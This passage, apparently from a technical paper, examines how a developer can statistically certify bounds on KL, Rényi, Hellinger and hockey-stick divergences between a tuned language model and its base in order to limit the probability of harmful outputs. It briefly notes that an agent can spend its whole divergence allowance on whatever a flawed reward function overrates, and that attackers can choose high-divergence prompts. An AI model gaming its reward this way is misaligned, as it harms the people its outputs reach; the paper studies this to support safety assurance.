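The correction depends on the tail assumption. If the developer assumes only that the moment of order 1.5 is at most 299, the same kind of argument gives a correction of 0.385 × 299/√M, or 8.1 nats at M = 200. If she assumes that the Rényi divergence of order 1.1 is at most 33 nats, the tail falls exponentially and the integral is below 0.000001 nats.

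A small M keeps the sampling noise low but makes the correction large. The table shows 99% upper bounds for the running example with v = 2,000. Every threshold is above 80, the largest observed value, so clipping changes none of the samples and their average stays at 30.

| M | Correction v/(4M) | Noise margin, Hoeffding | Bound on KL | Noise margin, empirical Bernstein (at most) | Bound on KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
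| 100 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 36.5 | 1.4 | 36.4 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 35.5 | 1.5 | 34.0 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 38.6 | 1.9 | 32.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 15.2 | 45.7 | 2.5 | 33.0 |

With Hoeffding's inequality, the best threshold is about 180 and the total margin is √v × (ln(1/δ)/2n)^(1/4), so halving the margin takes 16 times as many outputs. The range term in the empirical Bernstein bound is proportional to M/n instead of M/√n, so the developer can use a threshold near 640, and halving the margin takes about four times as many outputs.

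Both of these best thresholds rise with the sample size. *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data* (2019) also concludes that the best threshold rises for a related estimator, because variance matters less than bias as data accumulate. The developer has to choose M before she sees the sample, as with the smoothing share λ.

Every bound in the table is higher than the 31.4 nats she would get from the unclipped average with the same v. The assumption about v already limits how much rare outputs can add, and clipping adds a separate correction for them. She can reduce this correction by using the fact that no sampled log ratio exceeded M. At 99.5% confidence, P(L > M) is then at most ε = 0.00053, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a correction of √(vε) − Mε, or 0.98 nats at M = 100. If the sample standard deviation is 8, the total bound is 31.4 nats, the same as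 without clipping.

Clipping does help when the sample contains an extreme value. In the earlier example, where one output in a million has a log ratio of 30,000 nats, a sample containing such an output gives a bound of 34.4 nats from the plain average and 32.2 from Catoni's estimator. Clipping at 500 gives 32.0. In the other 99% of samples, clipping gives 31.9, half a nat worse than the plain average.

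### The witness condition

The witness condition of Grünwald and Mehta limits the missing part as a share of the KL instead of in nats. Applied to log ratios, it requires a threshold u and a fraction c, between 0 and 1, for which

E[ L × 1(L ≤ u) ] ≥ c × KL(P‖Q),

where 1(L ≤ u) is 1 for outputs with a log ratio of at most u and 0 for the rest. In other words, outputs with log ratios above u account for at most a share 1 − c of the KL. The left-hand side is never more than the truncated mean at u, so

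KL(P‖Q) ≤ E[min(L, u)] / c.

With u = 100 and c = 0.9, the developer would divide her upper limit on the truncated mean (at most 31.4 nats) by 0.9 and get at most 34.9 nats.

The condition can hold even when the variance is infinite. In the powers-of-two example, outputs with log ratios above 128 contribute 9% of the KL, so u = 128 and c = 0.91 work. The condition also holds if the mean of L² is at most B times the KL. Grünwald and Mehta prove that any u above B then works, with c = 1 − B/u. If v is 2,000 and the KL is at least 28, then B is about 71, and u = 1,000 gives c = 0.93. Dividing an estimate of 30 nats by 0.93 adds about 2.3 nats, while v/(4M) adds only 0.5 at the same threshold, so a developer who can defend v is better off using v directly.

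Every pair of distributions with a finite KL satisfies the condition for some u and c, because a large enough u captures any fraction of the mean below 1. The assumption therefore restricts the distributions only when the developer specifies u and c. Grünwald and Mehta need the same u and c to work for every candidate model in a class, and they give an example where no such values exist. The best predictor always has a loss of 1. Candidate j has a loss of 2j with probability 1/j and 0 otherwise, so it is worse by 1 on average. When j is a million, the candidate has only zero losses in 99% of samples of size 10,000, so it looks better than the best predictor in those samples.

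A certificate can fail in the same way. In the system with the 100,000-nat string, the string accounts for a quarter of the KL, so c can't exceed 0.75 for any u below 100,000. A developer who assumed u = 200 and c = 0.9 would certify a KL of at most about 33.9 when it is actually 40. In 37% of samples, she would see no evidence against her assumptions.

### From Hellinger distance to KL

Another route is to bound a different measure of distance and convert the result. The squared Hellinger distance is

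h² = Σ ( √p(x) − √q(x) )²,

which lies between 0 and 2. A sample can bound it for every P, because moving a slice of probability ε onto outputs that Q almost never produces changes it very little. If P starts out equal to Q, the move raises h² to about 2ε, whether the new log ratios are 100 or 1,000,000. The conversion to KL has to bring the size of those log ratios back in.

When L never exceeds a cap M, the conversion is

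KL(P‖Q) ≤ (2 + M) × h².

Birgé and Massart proved this in 1998, with the factor written as 4 + 2M because they define h² with an extra factor of one half. Combining their halved distance with the factor 2 + M would give half the correct bound. The conversion is useful only when P and Q are close. Two Gaussians with equal variance and a KL of 30 have h² = 1.999, so the formula gives roughly 2M, which is worse than the cap M itself. With h² = 0.001 and the cap of 11,767 nats from smoothing the base, the formula gives 11.8 nats.

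For ratios with no cap, Wong and Shen (1995), in *Probability Inequalities for Likelihood Ratios and Convergence Rates of Sieve MLES*, use a moment condition. For some κ between 0 and 1, let W be the mean under P of (p/q)^κ, counting only outputs where p/q is at least e^(1/κ). As Grünwald and Mehta restate the theorem, if W is finite and h² is at most 0.2, then

KL(P‖Q) ≤ ( 9.5 + (4/κ) × max{2, ln(W/h²)} ) × h².

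W is finite exactly when the Rényi divergence of order 1 + κ is finite, so this is the previous section's assumption in another form. If the order-1.1 divergence is at most 33 nats, W is at most e^3.3, or about 27. With h² = 0.01, the bound on KL is then 3.3 nats, compared with 33 from the assumption alone.

Under the witness condition, a lemma of Grünwald and Mehta implies that KL is at most (u + 2)/c times h². Setting u = M and c = 1 recovers the formula for capped ratios. The threshold u replaces the cap M, and the factor 1/c accounts for outputs whose log ratios exceed u.

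A cleverer conversion could not avoid the tail. Kaji (2026), in *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm*, proves that for all P and Q

T/3 ≤ KL(P‖Q) ≤ 3h² + T,

where T is the part of the mean of L that comes from outputs with p/q above 4, that is, with log ratios above 1.39 nats. KL is therefore within a constant multiple of h² exactly when T is. The cut-off of 4 is arbitrary, and any fixed number above 1 would do. In the running example nearly all of the 30 nats probably come from outputs above the cut-off, so bounding T is almost the same problem as bounding KL.

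The table applies these methods to one system, which is identical to its base except that it moves a slice of probability 0.0001 onto outputs with a log ratio of 1,000,000. Its KL is 100 nats and its h² is 0.0002. In 37% of samples of 10,000, every log ratio is zero.

| Method | What the developer must supply | Smallest correct value for this system |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated mean plus v/(4M) | v, a limit on the mean of L+² | 100,000,000 |
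| Truncated mean divided by c | u, the witness threshold | 1,000,000 |
| Hellinger distance with a capped ratio | M, the cap on L | 1,000,000 |
| Hellinger distance with a tail moment, κ = 0.1 | ln W | about 100,000 |

A sample of zeros would make much smaller values look generous in every row.

### Clipped importance weights

Clipping is common in off-policy evaluation, which uses data from an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. Suppose a developer has outputs from the base Q and wants the average loss of outputs from P. She weights each output's loss by w = p(x)/q(x), because the mean of w × loss under Q equals the mean loss under P. A few outputs with huge weights can dominate the average, so practitioners often replace w with min(w, R) for some limit R.

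In the four-output toy system, a leaked password has weight 10,000. With R = 1,000, the clipped estimate of the leak rate has a mean of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. When losses are never negative, clipping can only understate risk. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) calls the gap between the true and clipped means the clip bias, and removes it by assuming that the weights never exceed R, which is the cap assumption again. For rewards, as in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025), clipping makes a policy look worse than it is, so the certificate stays valid but becomes more conservative.

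*Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) reported no known work on offline learning that derived an expression for this bias, despite the method's broad use. But the bias can be bounded, and *Policy Optimization as Online Learning with Mediator Feedback* (2020) does so using Rényi divergences. At order 2, the inequality behind v/(4M) limits the missing weight to at most e^(D₂)/(4R). For the toy system, this bound is 0.025, while the true value is 0.009. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) describes choosing the clipping level as a hard problem without good practical solutions.

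*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) shows how to use the clipped weights to correct for clipping. It builds one confidence interval for the sampling error and a second for what clipping removed. The second is possible because unclipped weights average exactly 1 when Q covers everything P can produce. In the toy system, clipped weights average 0.991, so outputs with weights above R account for the missing 0.009. With costs between 0 and 1, the true average cost is at most the clipped average plus 0.009. Here that bound is 0.001 + 0.009 = 0.01, exactly the leak rate. The method works even if the logged data contain no leak. The weights of the other three outputs average about 0.99, so P must put about 1% of its probability on something the log doesn't contain.

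No such check exists for KL, because the mean of L is what the developer is trying to estimate, whereas the mean of the weights is known in advance. She can use the missing weight to estimate roughly how often P produces outputs with large ratios, but not how large those ratios are, and KL depends on both. When the KL is 30 nats, even the missing weight is little help, because almost all of P's probability lies on outputs with ratios above any practical R.

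## Divergences that can be bounded without a tail assumption

Some divergences depend almost entirely on how often P produces outputs with large log ratios, and hardly at all on how large those ratios are. For these, the developer can compute an upper confidence bound that holds for every P. However, each bound is still consistent with P having some probability of causing harm, however rarely the base produces that harm.

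### Hockey-stick divergence

Choose a number γ of at least 1. The hockey-stick divergence adds up the amounts by which p(x) exceeds γq(x):

H_γ(P‖Q) = Σ max( p(x) − γq(x), 0 ) = E_P[ max(1 − γe^-L, 0) ].

The second form follows because q(x)/p(x) is e^-L. An output whose log ratio is at most ln γ contributes nothing. An output whose log ratio exceeds ln γ by one nat contributes 0.63 times its probability, and at three nats this rises to 0.95 times. No output contributes more than its probability.

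In the four-output toy system with γ = 1,000, only the leaked password has p above γq, so the hockey-stick divergence is 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009. If the base's probability of leaking it fell from 10^-6 to 10^-1000, KL would rise from 0.12 to 23 nats, while the hockey-stick divergence would rise only from 0.009 to 0.01.

For any set of outputs A, P(A) − γQ(A) is the sum of p − γq over A, which is at most the sum of its positive parts. So if Δ is an upper bound on H_γ, then

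P(A) ≤ γQ(A) + Δ.

When Δ = H_γ, the inequality is an equality for the set of outputs where p exceeds γq, so H_γ is the smallest Δ for which it holds for every event.

### A bound from 10,000 outputs

Every term in the average lies between 0 and 1, so the developer can use Hoeffding's tighter bound for capped variables. In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2025) draw n outputs from P, average the terms and report the resulting limit, u. They prove that, for all P and Q, u is at least the true divergence with probability 1 − δ. If no sampled log ratio exceeds ln γ, the average is 0 and the formula reduces to u = 1 − δ^(1/n).

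In the running example, all 10,000 log ratios are at most 80. With γ = e^80, every term is zero and u is 0.00046, so with 99% confidence every event A satisfies

P(A) ≤ e^80 Q(A) + 0.00046.

The developer must normally choose γ before she sees the sample, but she may set ln γ to the largest log ratio she observes. With 99% confidence, at most 0.00046 of P's probability lies above that value, because all 10,000 outputs miss the top 0.00046 of the distribution in only 1% of samples.

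The first term is below 0.00046 only when Q(A) is under about 10^-38. For harms less rare under the base, she needs a smaller γ and must accept a larger Δ. The table assumes her log ratios look like those of two shifted Gaussians with a KL of 30, apart from the one output at 80.

| ln γ | Δ at 99% | Limit on P(A) if Q(A) = 10^-20 | If Q(A) = 10^-30 | If Q(A) = 10^-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.055 | 0.072 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
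| 50 | 0.0058 | none | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |
| 60 | 0.00084 | none | 0.00096 | 0.00084 |
| 80 | 0.00046 | none | none | 0.00047 |
| KL known to be exactly 30 | – | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Each of the first four rows is a 99% bound on its own. To use all four together, she would compute each at δ/4. She can also add 0.015 to the sample average for any γ, which gives bounds that hold for every γ at once. This follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of the whole observed distribution.

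The hockey-stick bounds assume nothing about the tail, yet they are much stronger than the KL bound in the last row, which assumes that the developer knows the KL exactly. KL is an average, so it can be the same for a system whose log ratios are all near 30 and one that has log ratios of 3,000 in one output out of 100, but we can tell the two apart from the sample.

The developer doesn't need Q to bound the probability of one harm that she can recognise. If she reads all 10,000 outputs and none contains that harm, the same formula gives P(A) ≤ 0.00046. The hockey-stick bound covers every event at once, including harms she hasn't thought of or wouldn't recognise, but to show that any one of them is unlikely under P, she needs an argument that Q(A) is tiny.

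Certifying a smaller Δ takes more outputs. If no log ratio in the sample exceeds ln γ, it takes roughly ln(1/δ)/Δ outputs, which is 4.6 million for Δ = 10^-6 at 99% confidence. If some log ratios exceed ln γ, so that the terms average half of Δ, the rule of Chua and colleagues requires 30 million.

### How differential privacy uses the bound

A training algorithm is differentially private with parameters γ and Δ if P(A) ≤ γQ(A) + Δ for every event A and any two datasets that differ in one person's record, where P and Q are the algorithm's output distributions on the two datasets. The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, adds Gaussian noise at each of thousands of training steps. Researchers cover all pairs of datasets by deriving a dominating pair, a single P and Q whose hockey-stick divergence at every γ is at least as large as that of the output distributions for any pair of datasets. The log ratio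 for the whole run is then a sum over steps, which is easy to simulate, but the hockey-stick divergence often has no simple formula.

Wang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) found in *A Randomized Approach to Tight Privacy Accounting* that existing methods estimated this divergence well but bounded it loosely. In a test with 1,200 noisy steps, where the exact answer is known, the estimates from two methods matched the true curve. However, one method's proven upper bound was loose everywhere, and the other's was looser than an older method's when Δ was below 10^-10.

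Their solution is a rule called estimate-verify-release. The trainer estimates the privacy parameters by any method, checks the estimate by simulating log ratios and averaging the terms, and runs the training only if the average is low enough. Otherwise the procedure outputs nothing. Wang and colleagues prove that the whole procedure is private with leftover Δ as long as the check has at most a Δ probability of passing any algorithm whose true divergence exceeds Δ.

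The proof considers two cases. If the algorithm's true divergence is at most Δ, running it is private whether or not the check passes. If its true divergence is higher, the procedure produces an output with probability at most Δ, so any event involving that output also has probability at most Δ. Since Δ already includes the chance of a wrong decision, the final guarantee has no separate confidence level.

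The check needs enough simulated log ratios to make a wrong pass this unlikely. If the check passes only when the average is below Δ − t, and the mean square of the terms is at most ν, then

m ≥ (2ν/t²) × ln(1/Δ)

simulations are enough. This is the same lower-tail inequality that Maurer proved for nonnegative variables, with the failure probability set to Δ. Terms between 0 and 1 have a mean square no larger than their mean, so choosing t = Δ/2 gives m = 8 ln(1/Δ)/Δ, or about 110 million for Δ = 10^-6. For noise with a known distribution, Wang and colleagues derive a smaller ν and so need fewer simulations.

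Their verifier avoids the impossibility result of Gilbert and McMillan because it uses the formula for the log ratio, not just the algorithm's outputs. The developer in the running example also has exact log ratios, so she can use a similar rule. Suppose she decides in advance to deploy only if none of 10,000 test outputs has a log ratio above 80. If a share s of P's outputs exceeds 80, the chance that the system passes and its first deployed output exceeds 80 is s(1 − s)^10,000. This is never more than 0.000037, whatever s is. So

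Pr( the system passes, and its first output is in A ) ≤ e^80 Q(A) + 0.000037.

The leftover is 12 times smaller than 0.00046 because it applies to the whole procedure. It does not bound P(A) for a particular system that has passed.

### What small leftovers cost

Later work on privacy needs similarly large samples. Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms*, give an explicit formula for the chance that the check wrongly passes, using only the fact that each term lies between 0 and 1. In the case above, where Δ is 10^-6 and the average is half of Δ, their formula requires 43 million samples, compared with 30 million for the sharper rule. They note that the number grows as 1/Δ and may be prohibitive when Δ is small. Chua and colleagues computed their bounds at 99.9% confidence to compare a new way of forming training batches with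 the standard one. The new method's bound was lower in most cases, but not when the standard method's Δ was below 10^-7, where their sample was too small to give a tight bound.

Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, estimate that the method typically needs on the order of ln(1/Δ)/Δ samples. They ran it on more than 60 training configurations, with Δ mostly around 10^-5, and each took between 12 minutes and 12 hours on 16 to 32 processor cores. The certified bound required at most about 1% more training noise than trusting the plain average of the terms, so certification adds little noise once the sample is large enough.

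The largest case comes from a production system that Dong and Ganesh (2026) describe in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*. For a Δ of about 1.3 × 10^-8, they drew 7.5 billion samples at each noise level they tried, or about five times ln(1/Δ)/Δ. Each level took 300 processor-days. The computation let them reduce the training noise by 25% with the same privacy guarantee.

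The samples in these studies are lists of simulated random numbers, while each of the developer's samples is a text of up to 1,000 tokens that she has to generate with one model and score with another. Her 7.5 billion samples could therefore contain 7.5 trillion tokens.

Privacy researchers also have shortcuts that the developer lacks. Chua and colleagues choose a set of outcomes that provably contains every log ratio above ln γ, sample only from that set, and multiply the result by the set's probability, p. This reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/p. Dong and Özgür compute a quick upper bound on each log ratio and do the slower exact calculation only when the bound exceeds ln γ. Both methods rely on the formula for Gaussian noise. The developer can't use them because she doesn't know which texts have log ratios above 80.

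### Rényi divergences of order below 1

The Rényi formula also works for orders α between 0 and 1, where it can be written as

D_α(P‖Q) = −ln( E_P[ e^(−(1−α)L) ] ) / (1 − α).

A huge log ratio makes e^(−(1−α)L) almost zero, but never negative. Suppose that all but a share ε of P's outputs have L ≤ K. Those outputs alone make the average at least (1 − ε) e^(−(1−α)K), so

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ K + ln(1/(1 − ε)) / (1 − α).

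The developer can get K and ε from the sample without assuming anything about the tail. In the running example, K = 80 and ε = 0.00046 give a bound of 80.001 nats at order 1/2. She can get a tighter bound from the middle of the sample. If the log ratios are spread like those of the shifted Gaussians, she can be 99% confident that at least half of P's outputs have log ratios below 30.2, which lowers the bound to 31.6 nats. The order-1/2 divergence equals −2 ln(1 − h²/2), where h² is the squared Hellinger distance from the previous section.

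The bound grows without limit as the order approaches 1, so the argument gives no bound on KL, the divergence of order 1. With K = 80 and ε = 0.00046, the bound is 540 nats at order 0.999999.

Nor does a bound at a lower order rule out harms that the base never produces. Sorting outputs into harmful and harmless gives, for Q(A) = 0,

P(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−(1−α)D_α/α).

At order 1/2 with 31.6 nats, the right-hand side equals 1 when rounded to 13 decimal places. At order 0.999999 with 540 nats, it is 0.00054, which is close to the hockey-stick leftover.

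### Total variation and a base that contains P

Total variation is the hockey-stick divergence at γ = 1, so the sample bounds it too, and P(A) is at most Q(A) plus that bound. The bound is useful only for systems that almost always behave like their base. In the running example, nearly every output is far more likely under P than under Q, so the total variation is almost 1 and the bound is uninformative. Even a total variation of 0.01 allows one output in a hundred to be something the base never produces. Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent can use that entire allowance on whatever its reward function scores too highly.

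Another option is to keep KL but change the reference. Let

Q̃ = (1 − η)Q + ηP

for some small share η. As with the mixture that McAllester and Stratos used, no log ratio against Q̃ exceeds ln(1/η). The developer can compute q̃ at each sampled output because she knows p and q there. With η = 10^-30, the cap is 69 nats, far below the 11,767 that smoothing with random tokens required. If the sample variance is 60, as it would be for the shifted Gaussians, the empirical Bernstein bound gives KL(P‖Q̃) ≤ 30.3 nats at 99% confidence, with no assumption about P.

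With smoothing, she had to argue that random tokens are almost never harmful. No such argument is necessary here, because Q̃(A) is at most Q(A) + η whatever P does. The KL event bound then gives

P(A) ≤ ( KL(P‖Q̃) + ln 2 ) / ln( 1/(Q(A) + η) ).

For Q(A) = 10^-20, the limit on P(A) is 0.67, the same as for a KL of 30 from Q itself. But the denominator can't exceed ln(1/η), so P(A) may still be as high as 0.45 when Q(A) is zero. Making η smaller raises the cap, which loosens the confidence bound. With η = e^-1,000,000, the sharper formula for capped ratios gives a KL of at most 980 nats, so the limit on P(A) for a harm with zero probability under Q is about 0.001. Reducing η further hardly lowers that limit.

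### Why some probability is always left over

With all these divergences, P(A) can stay above zero even when Q(A) is zero, whereas a finite KL forces P(A) towards zero as Q(A) goes to zero. No divergence that does this can have a useful upper bound from samples without assumptions.

To prove this, take any divergence D with the property. For each finite limit B, there is a function g, with g(x) → 0 as x → 0, such that D(P‖Q) ≤ B implies P(A) ≤ g(Q(A)) for every A. Suppose U is a distribution-free 99% upper bound on D. As in the argument about hidden mass, change P to P′ by moving probability ε onto a set T that has tiny probability under Q, so that P′(T) = ε. If Q(T) is small enough that g(Q(T)) < ε, then D(P′‖Q) > B, so U ≤ B with probability at most 1% on samples from the altered system.

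The rest of the proof is the same as for KL, and U is infinite in at least 99% of samples from P. The result also covers every Rényi divergence of order above 1, since an upper bound on any of these is also an upper bound on KL.

The gap also has a minimum size. The random-slice argument used for capped ratios applies to any method that takes 10,000 outputs and returns a limit on P(A) for each value of Q(A), valid at 99% confidence for every P. It shows that in at least 80% of samples, the method's limit must be 0.0003 or more for sets where Q(A) is close to zero. The hockey-stick leftover of 0.00046 is therefore close to the best possible.

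| Divergence | 99% upper bound in the running example | Limit on P(A) when Q(A) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey-stick, γ = e^80 | 0.00046 | 0.00046 |
| Total variation | almost 1 | none |
| Rényi, order 1/2 | 31.6 nats | almost 1 |
| KL from Q̃, η = 10^-30 | 30.3 nats | 0.45 |
| KL from Q, and Rényi orders above 1 | infinite | zero, if the divergence were known to be finite |

### The leftover over many uses

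If the hockey-stick divergence is Δ, P can be written as a mixture of two distributions. With probability 1 − Δ, the output comes from a distribution in which every output is at most γ/(1 − Δ) times as likely as under the base. With probability Δ, it comes from a distribution that the bound does not constrain. The outputs from this second distribution may all be harmless, but in a safety case the developer has to assume that they are not.

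If Δ is 0.00046 and a deployed system answers 1,000 independent requests, the chance that at least one answer comes from the unrestricted part is 37%. For 10,000 requests it is 99%, and a million requests would produce about 460 such answers. Wang and colleagues also treat Δ as a limit on the chance of a severe breach, such as the exposure of a whole dataset, and argue that it should therefore be extremely small. They question a common guideline that sets Δ near one over the number of records, though even this guideline would put Δ below one in a billion for the largest training sets.

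The number of test outputs the developer needs grows with the number of uses. To keep the total chance of an unrestricted answer below 1% over N uses, she needs Δ = 0.01/N, and certifying that at 99% confidence takes about 460N clean outputs, or 460 million for a million uses. If she instead relies on the rule of deploying only after a clean sample, then with about 37 test outputs per use, there is less than a 1% chance that a system passes and then produces a log ratio above her threshold.

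## Long outputs, many prompts and repeated checks

The bounds so far treat an output as a single draw with one log ratio. In practice, a model writes one token at a time, users send it many different prompts, and the developer checks a series of candidate versions more than once.

### The chain rule

Write x_t for the t-th token of an output, counting the end marker as a token, and call everything before it the prefix. The log ratio of the output is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Given a prefix, the average log ratio of the next token under P is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions,

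d_t = Σ p(a | prefix) × ln( p(a | prefix) / q(a | prefix) ), over all tokens a.

Averaging over outputs gives the chain rule,

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[ d_1 + d_2 + … + d_N ].

In the running example, a KL of 30 nats over 1,000 tokens is an average next-token KL of 0.03 nats over prefixes sampled from P. If the developer instead averages d_t over prefixes from the base or a standard document collection, the result can be far lower when P sometimes produces prefixes that the base rarely produces.

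### Averaging over the next token exactly

The plain estimator adds up the log ratios of the tokens sampled from P. Amini and colleagues replace each log ratio with d_t, which the developer can compute exactly from the two models' probabilities for all 128,000 possible next tokens. The sum of the d_t along one output, R, has mean KL(P‖Q) and, unlike L, is never negative. The developer can therefore apply the bounds for nonnegative variables to R directly, without dropping the negative part of L and losing up to 0.37 nats.

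R can have a larger variance than L, even when both variances are finite. Amini and colleagues also state a theorem that rules this out, but its proof wrongly treats the terms for different steps as if they came from independent outputs, ignoring the correlations between steps. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, gives a counterexample with two-token outputs.

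| Output | p | q | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| bx | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.69 | 1.24 |
| bz | 0 | 1/2 | – | – |

L is ln 2 for both outputs that P can write, so a single sample gives the KL exactly. R is 0.14 or 1.24 with equal probability, so it has the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.55. The first token's log ratio is 0.69 for a and −0.41 for b. The second token adds nothing after a and 1.10 after b, which cancels the difference in L. R replaces the first token's log ratio with its average, 0.14, so nothing cancels the second token's variation.

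In general, L = R + E, where E is the sum of the differences between each token's log ratio and d_t. The variance of R is therefore no larger than that of L exactly when the covariance of R and E is at least −½ times the variance of E. This condition can fail if unlikely tokens early in an output tend to lead to lower divergence later. Re and colleagues recommend using L − α(L − R), with α chosen to minimise the variance. With the best α, this estimate never has a higher variance than L, and in the counterexample the best α is zero. Fitting α on the same outputs the developer averages can bias the estimate, so she should fit it on different ones.

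How much R helps depends on the models. Re and colleagues measured the variance of R as a share of the variance of L for outputs of up to 256 tokens.

| P compared with Q | Variance of R ÷ variance of L |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 tuned for positive film reviews, against GPT-2 before tuning | 0.86 |
| Tülu-3 (8 billion parameters) after preference training, against before | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2 (9 billion parameters) after three rounds of preference training, against before | 0.32 |
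| Gemma-2 after one round, against the round before it | 0.06 to 0.11 |

The gain is largest when the two models are close. R had the larger variance on 63 of the 4,096 prompts, all from the Tülu-3 comparison, where they made up 12% of the prompts. On those 63 prompts the median ratio was 1.13, and fitting α lowered it to 0.97.

Re and colleagues also repeated the original film-review experiment, with outputs of up to 50 tokens, and estimated a KL of 6.69 nats, against 6.76 in the first version. The standard deviation of a single output was 3.32 nats for L, close to the 3.6 implied by Amini and colleagues' figures, 2.05 for R and 1.90 with a fitted α. For the same two models, R's variance was about 38% of L's at 50 tokens and 86% at 256, so the reduction may be even smaller at 1,000 tokens.

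The estimator is useful in training, where each update relies on a handful of outputs. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the exact next-token KL in the penalty and 18 with the plain log ratio, varying the weight of the penalty. Models trained with the exact KL made up 76% of those with the best available trade-off between reward and KL, and 95% of the subset with a KL below 5 nats. Summing over the whole vocabulary takes memory, and *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a sum over only the top tokens tracks the exact value closely. The truncated sum is fine for training, but a certificate needs the full sum, because an omitted token can have a huge log ratio even if its probability under P is tiny.

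### What exact next-token KL cannot reach

R removes the noise from P's random choice of token at each visited prefix. Suppose P begins one output in 10,000 with a token whose log ratio is 80 nats. That token adds 0.008 nats to d_1 in every sampled output, even when P never writes it. The developer can then append the token herself and run both models on the continuation.

Re and colleagues tested how much rare behaviour this kind of averaging can reveal by estimating how often GPT-2 writes each of 7,647 short English phrases. At each point in 4,000 sampled texts, they used the model's probabilities for the remaining words of the phrase. About 80% of the estimates had a relative error of at most 20%, compared with 11% when they counted phrases in the same number of texts. Counting found none of the phrases of seven or more tokens, even in four million texts. But they had to choose each phrase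 in advance, and the developer doesn't know which strings to look for.

R omits the part of the KL that comes after prefixes no sampled output reached. An example is the earlier system that opens one output in 20,000 with an ordinary sentence and then writes nonsense. If 900 tokens of nonsense add 10 nats each when they occur, they raise the KL by 0.45 nats. At 80 nats each, they raise it by 3.6. R includes none of this in the 61% of samples where the opening sentence never appears.

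In the running example, the allowance for hidden mass adds far more to the bound than variance does. If the log ratios have a standard deviation of 8 nats, the textbook 99% margin is 0.19 nats. Cutting the variance by a factor of about 17, the best result Re and colleagues report for KL, would reduce that margin to 0.05 nats. The allowance for hidden mass under the cap of 11,767 nats is 5.4 nats, and using R doesn't change it. The developer still needs a cap or a moment bound, now on R.

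Per-token smoothing keeps every d_t below ln(V/λ), so R has the same cap as L. Smoothing whole sequences keeps L below 11,767 nats, but R can exceed that cap. The smoothed base's next-token probabilities depend on the probability, given the prefix, that the text came from the random component. After a long ordinary prefix that probability is tiny, so a token that the unsmoothed base never produces can have a log ratio of thousands of nats. An output may contain no such token and still pass many points where P could have produced one. Each of those points adds to R, and the total can reach millions of nats, although only with a tiny probability.

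*Estimating Great Expectations* also describes the ideal version of this method. If the developer knew the expected total log ratio given each prefix, she could build an estimator with zero variance. But she would then already know the KL, which is the expected total given the empty prefix.

### How the cap grows with length

With whole-sequence smoothing, the cap is M = N ln V + ln(1/λ), where N is the maximum output length in tokens, so each additional token raises it by 11.76 nats. Only the permitted length changes in the table; the sample still has a mean of 30 nats and a largest log ratio of 80. The sharper formula is the one based on Maurer's inequality, and the betting bound uses three quarters of the maximum stake.

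| Longest output (tokens) | Cap M (nats) | 99% bound from 10,000 outputs, sharper formula | Same, betting | Outputs needed for a bound of 31, sharper formula | Same, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,183 | 36.3 | 31.2 | 338,000 | 14,000 |
| 1,000 | 11,767 | 54 | 37.3 | 3.4 million | 76,000 |
| 10,000 | 117,605 | 163 | 102 | 34 million | 725,000 |

The sample size grows roughly in proportion to the output length, and each output is also longer, so the number of tokens she has to generate can grow as the square of the length.

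Longer outputs will usually have a larger mean too. If the two models differ by 0.03 nats per token at every length, the means for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens are 3, 30 and 300 nats, and the sharper formula gives bounds of 5.4, 54 and 542 nats. The bound per token is the same at each length, but the limit on the probability of harm depends on the total. If the smoothed base gives a harm probability 10^-20, a bound of 5.4 nats limits P(A) to 0.13, while bounds of 54 and 542 nats do not limit it.

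The sample size is 10,000, the number of independent outputs. The developer has up to 10 million next-token KLs, each below 18.7 nats under per-token smoothing with λ = 0.001, but they are not independent. In the earlier example, the 900 nonsense tokens all come in one output or not at all. If the KLs were independent, the allowance for hidden mass would be about 0.009 nats per output instead of 8.6.

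### Averages over prompts

Each prompt x has its own pair of output distributions and its own divergence, KL_x. If the developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from some source and samples one output for each, the sample average estimates the mean of KL_x over that source, and her certificate bounds that mean. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues also define risk as an average over the contexts the agent meets.

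Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has a divergence of 10,000 nats and every other prompt has 30, so the mean is 30.1. A sample of 10,000 prompts would miss the high-divergence prompts 90% of the time, but even a perfect measurement would change the certificate by only 0.1 nats. A service that handles ten million requests a day from the same source would receive about 100 of these prompts daily, and a user who found one could send it repeatedly. The system could respond to them in ways the base never would.

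Because KL_x is never negative, its average limits how common prompts with a large divergence can be. If the mean is at most 31.4 nats, at most 0.31% of prompts can have a divergence above 10,000 nats, and at most 3.1% can have one above 1,000.

The bound applies only to the prompt distribution she sampled from. If no prompt is more than W times as common in deployment as in that distribution, the mean divergence in deployment is at most W times the mean she bounded, so with W = 10 a bound of 31.4 nats becomes 314 nats. There is no useful W for an attacker who deliberately chooses prompts.

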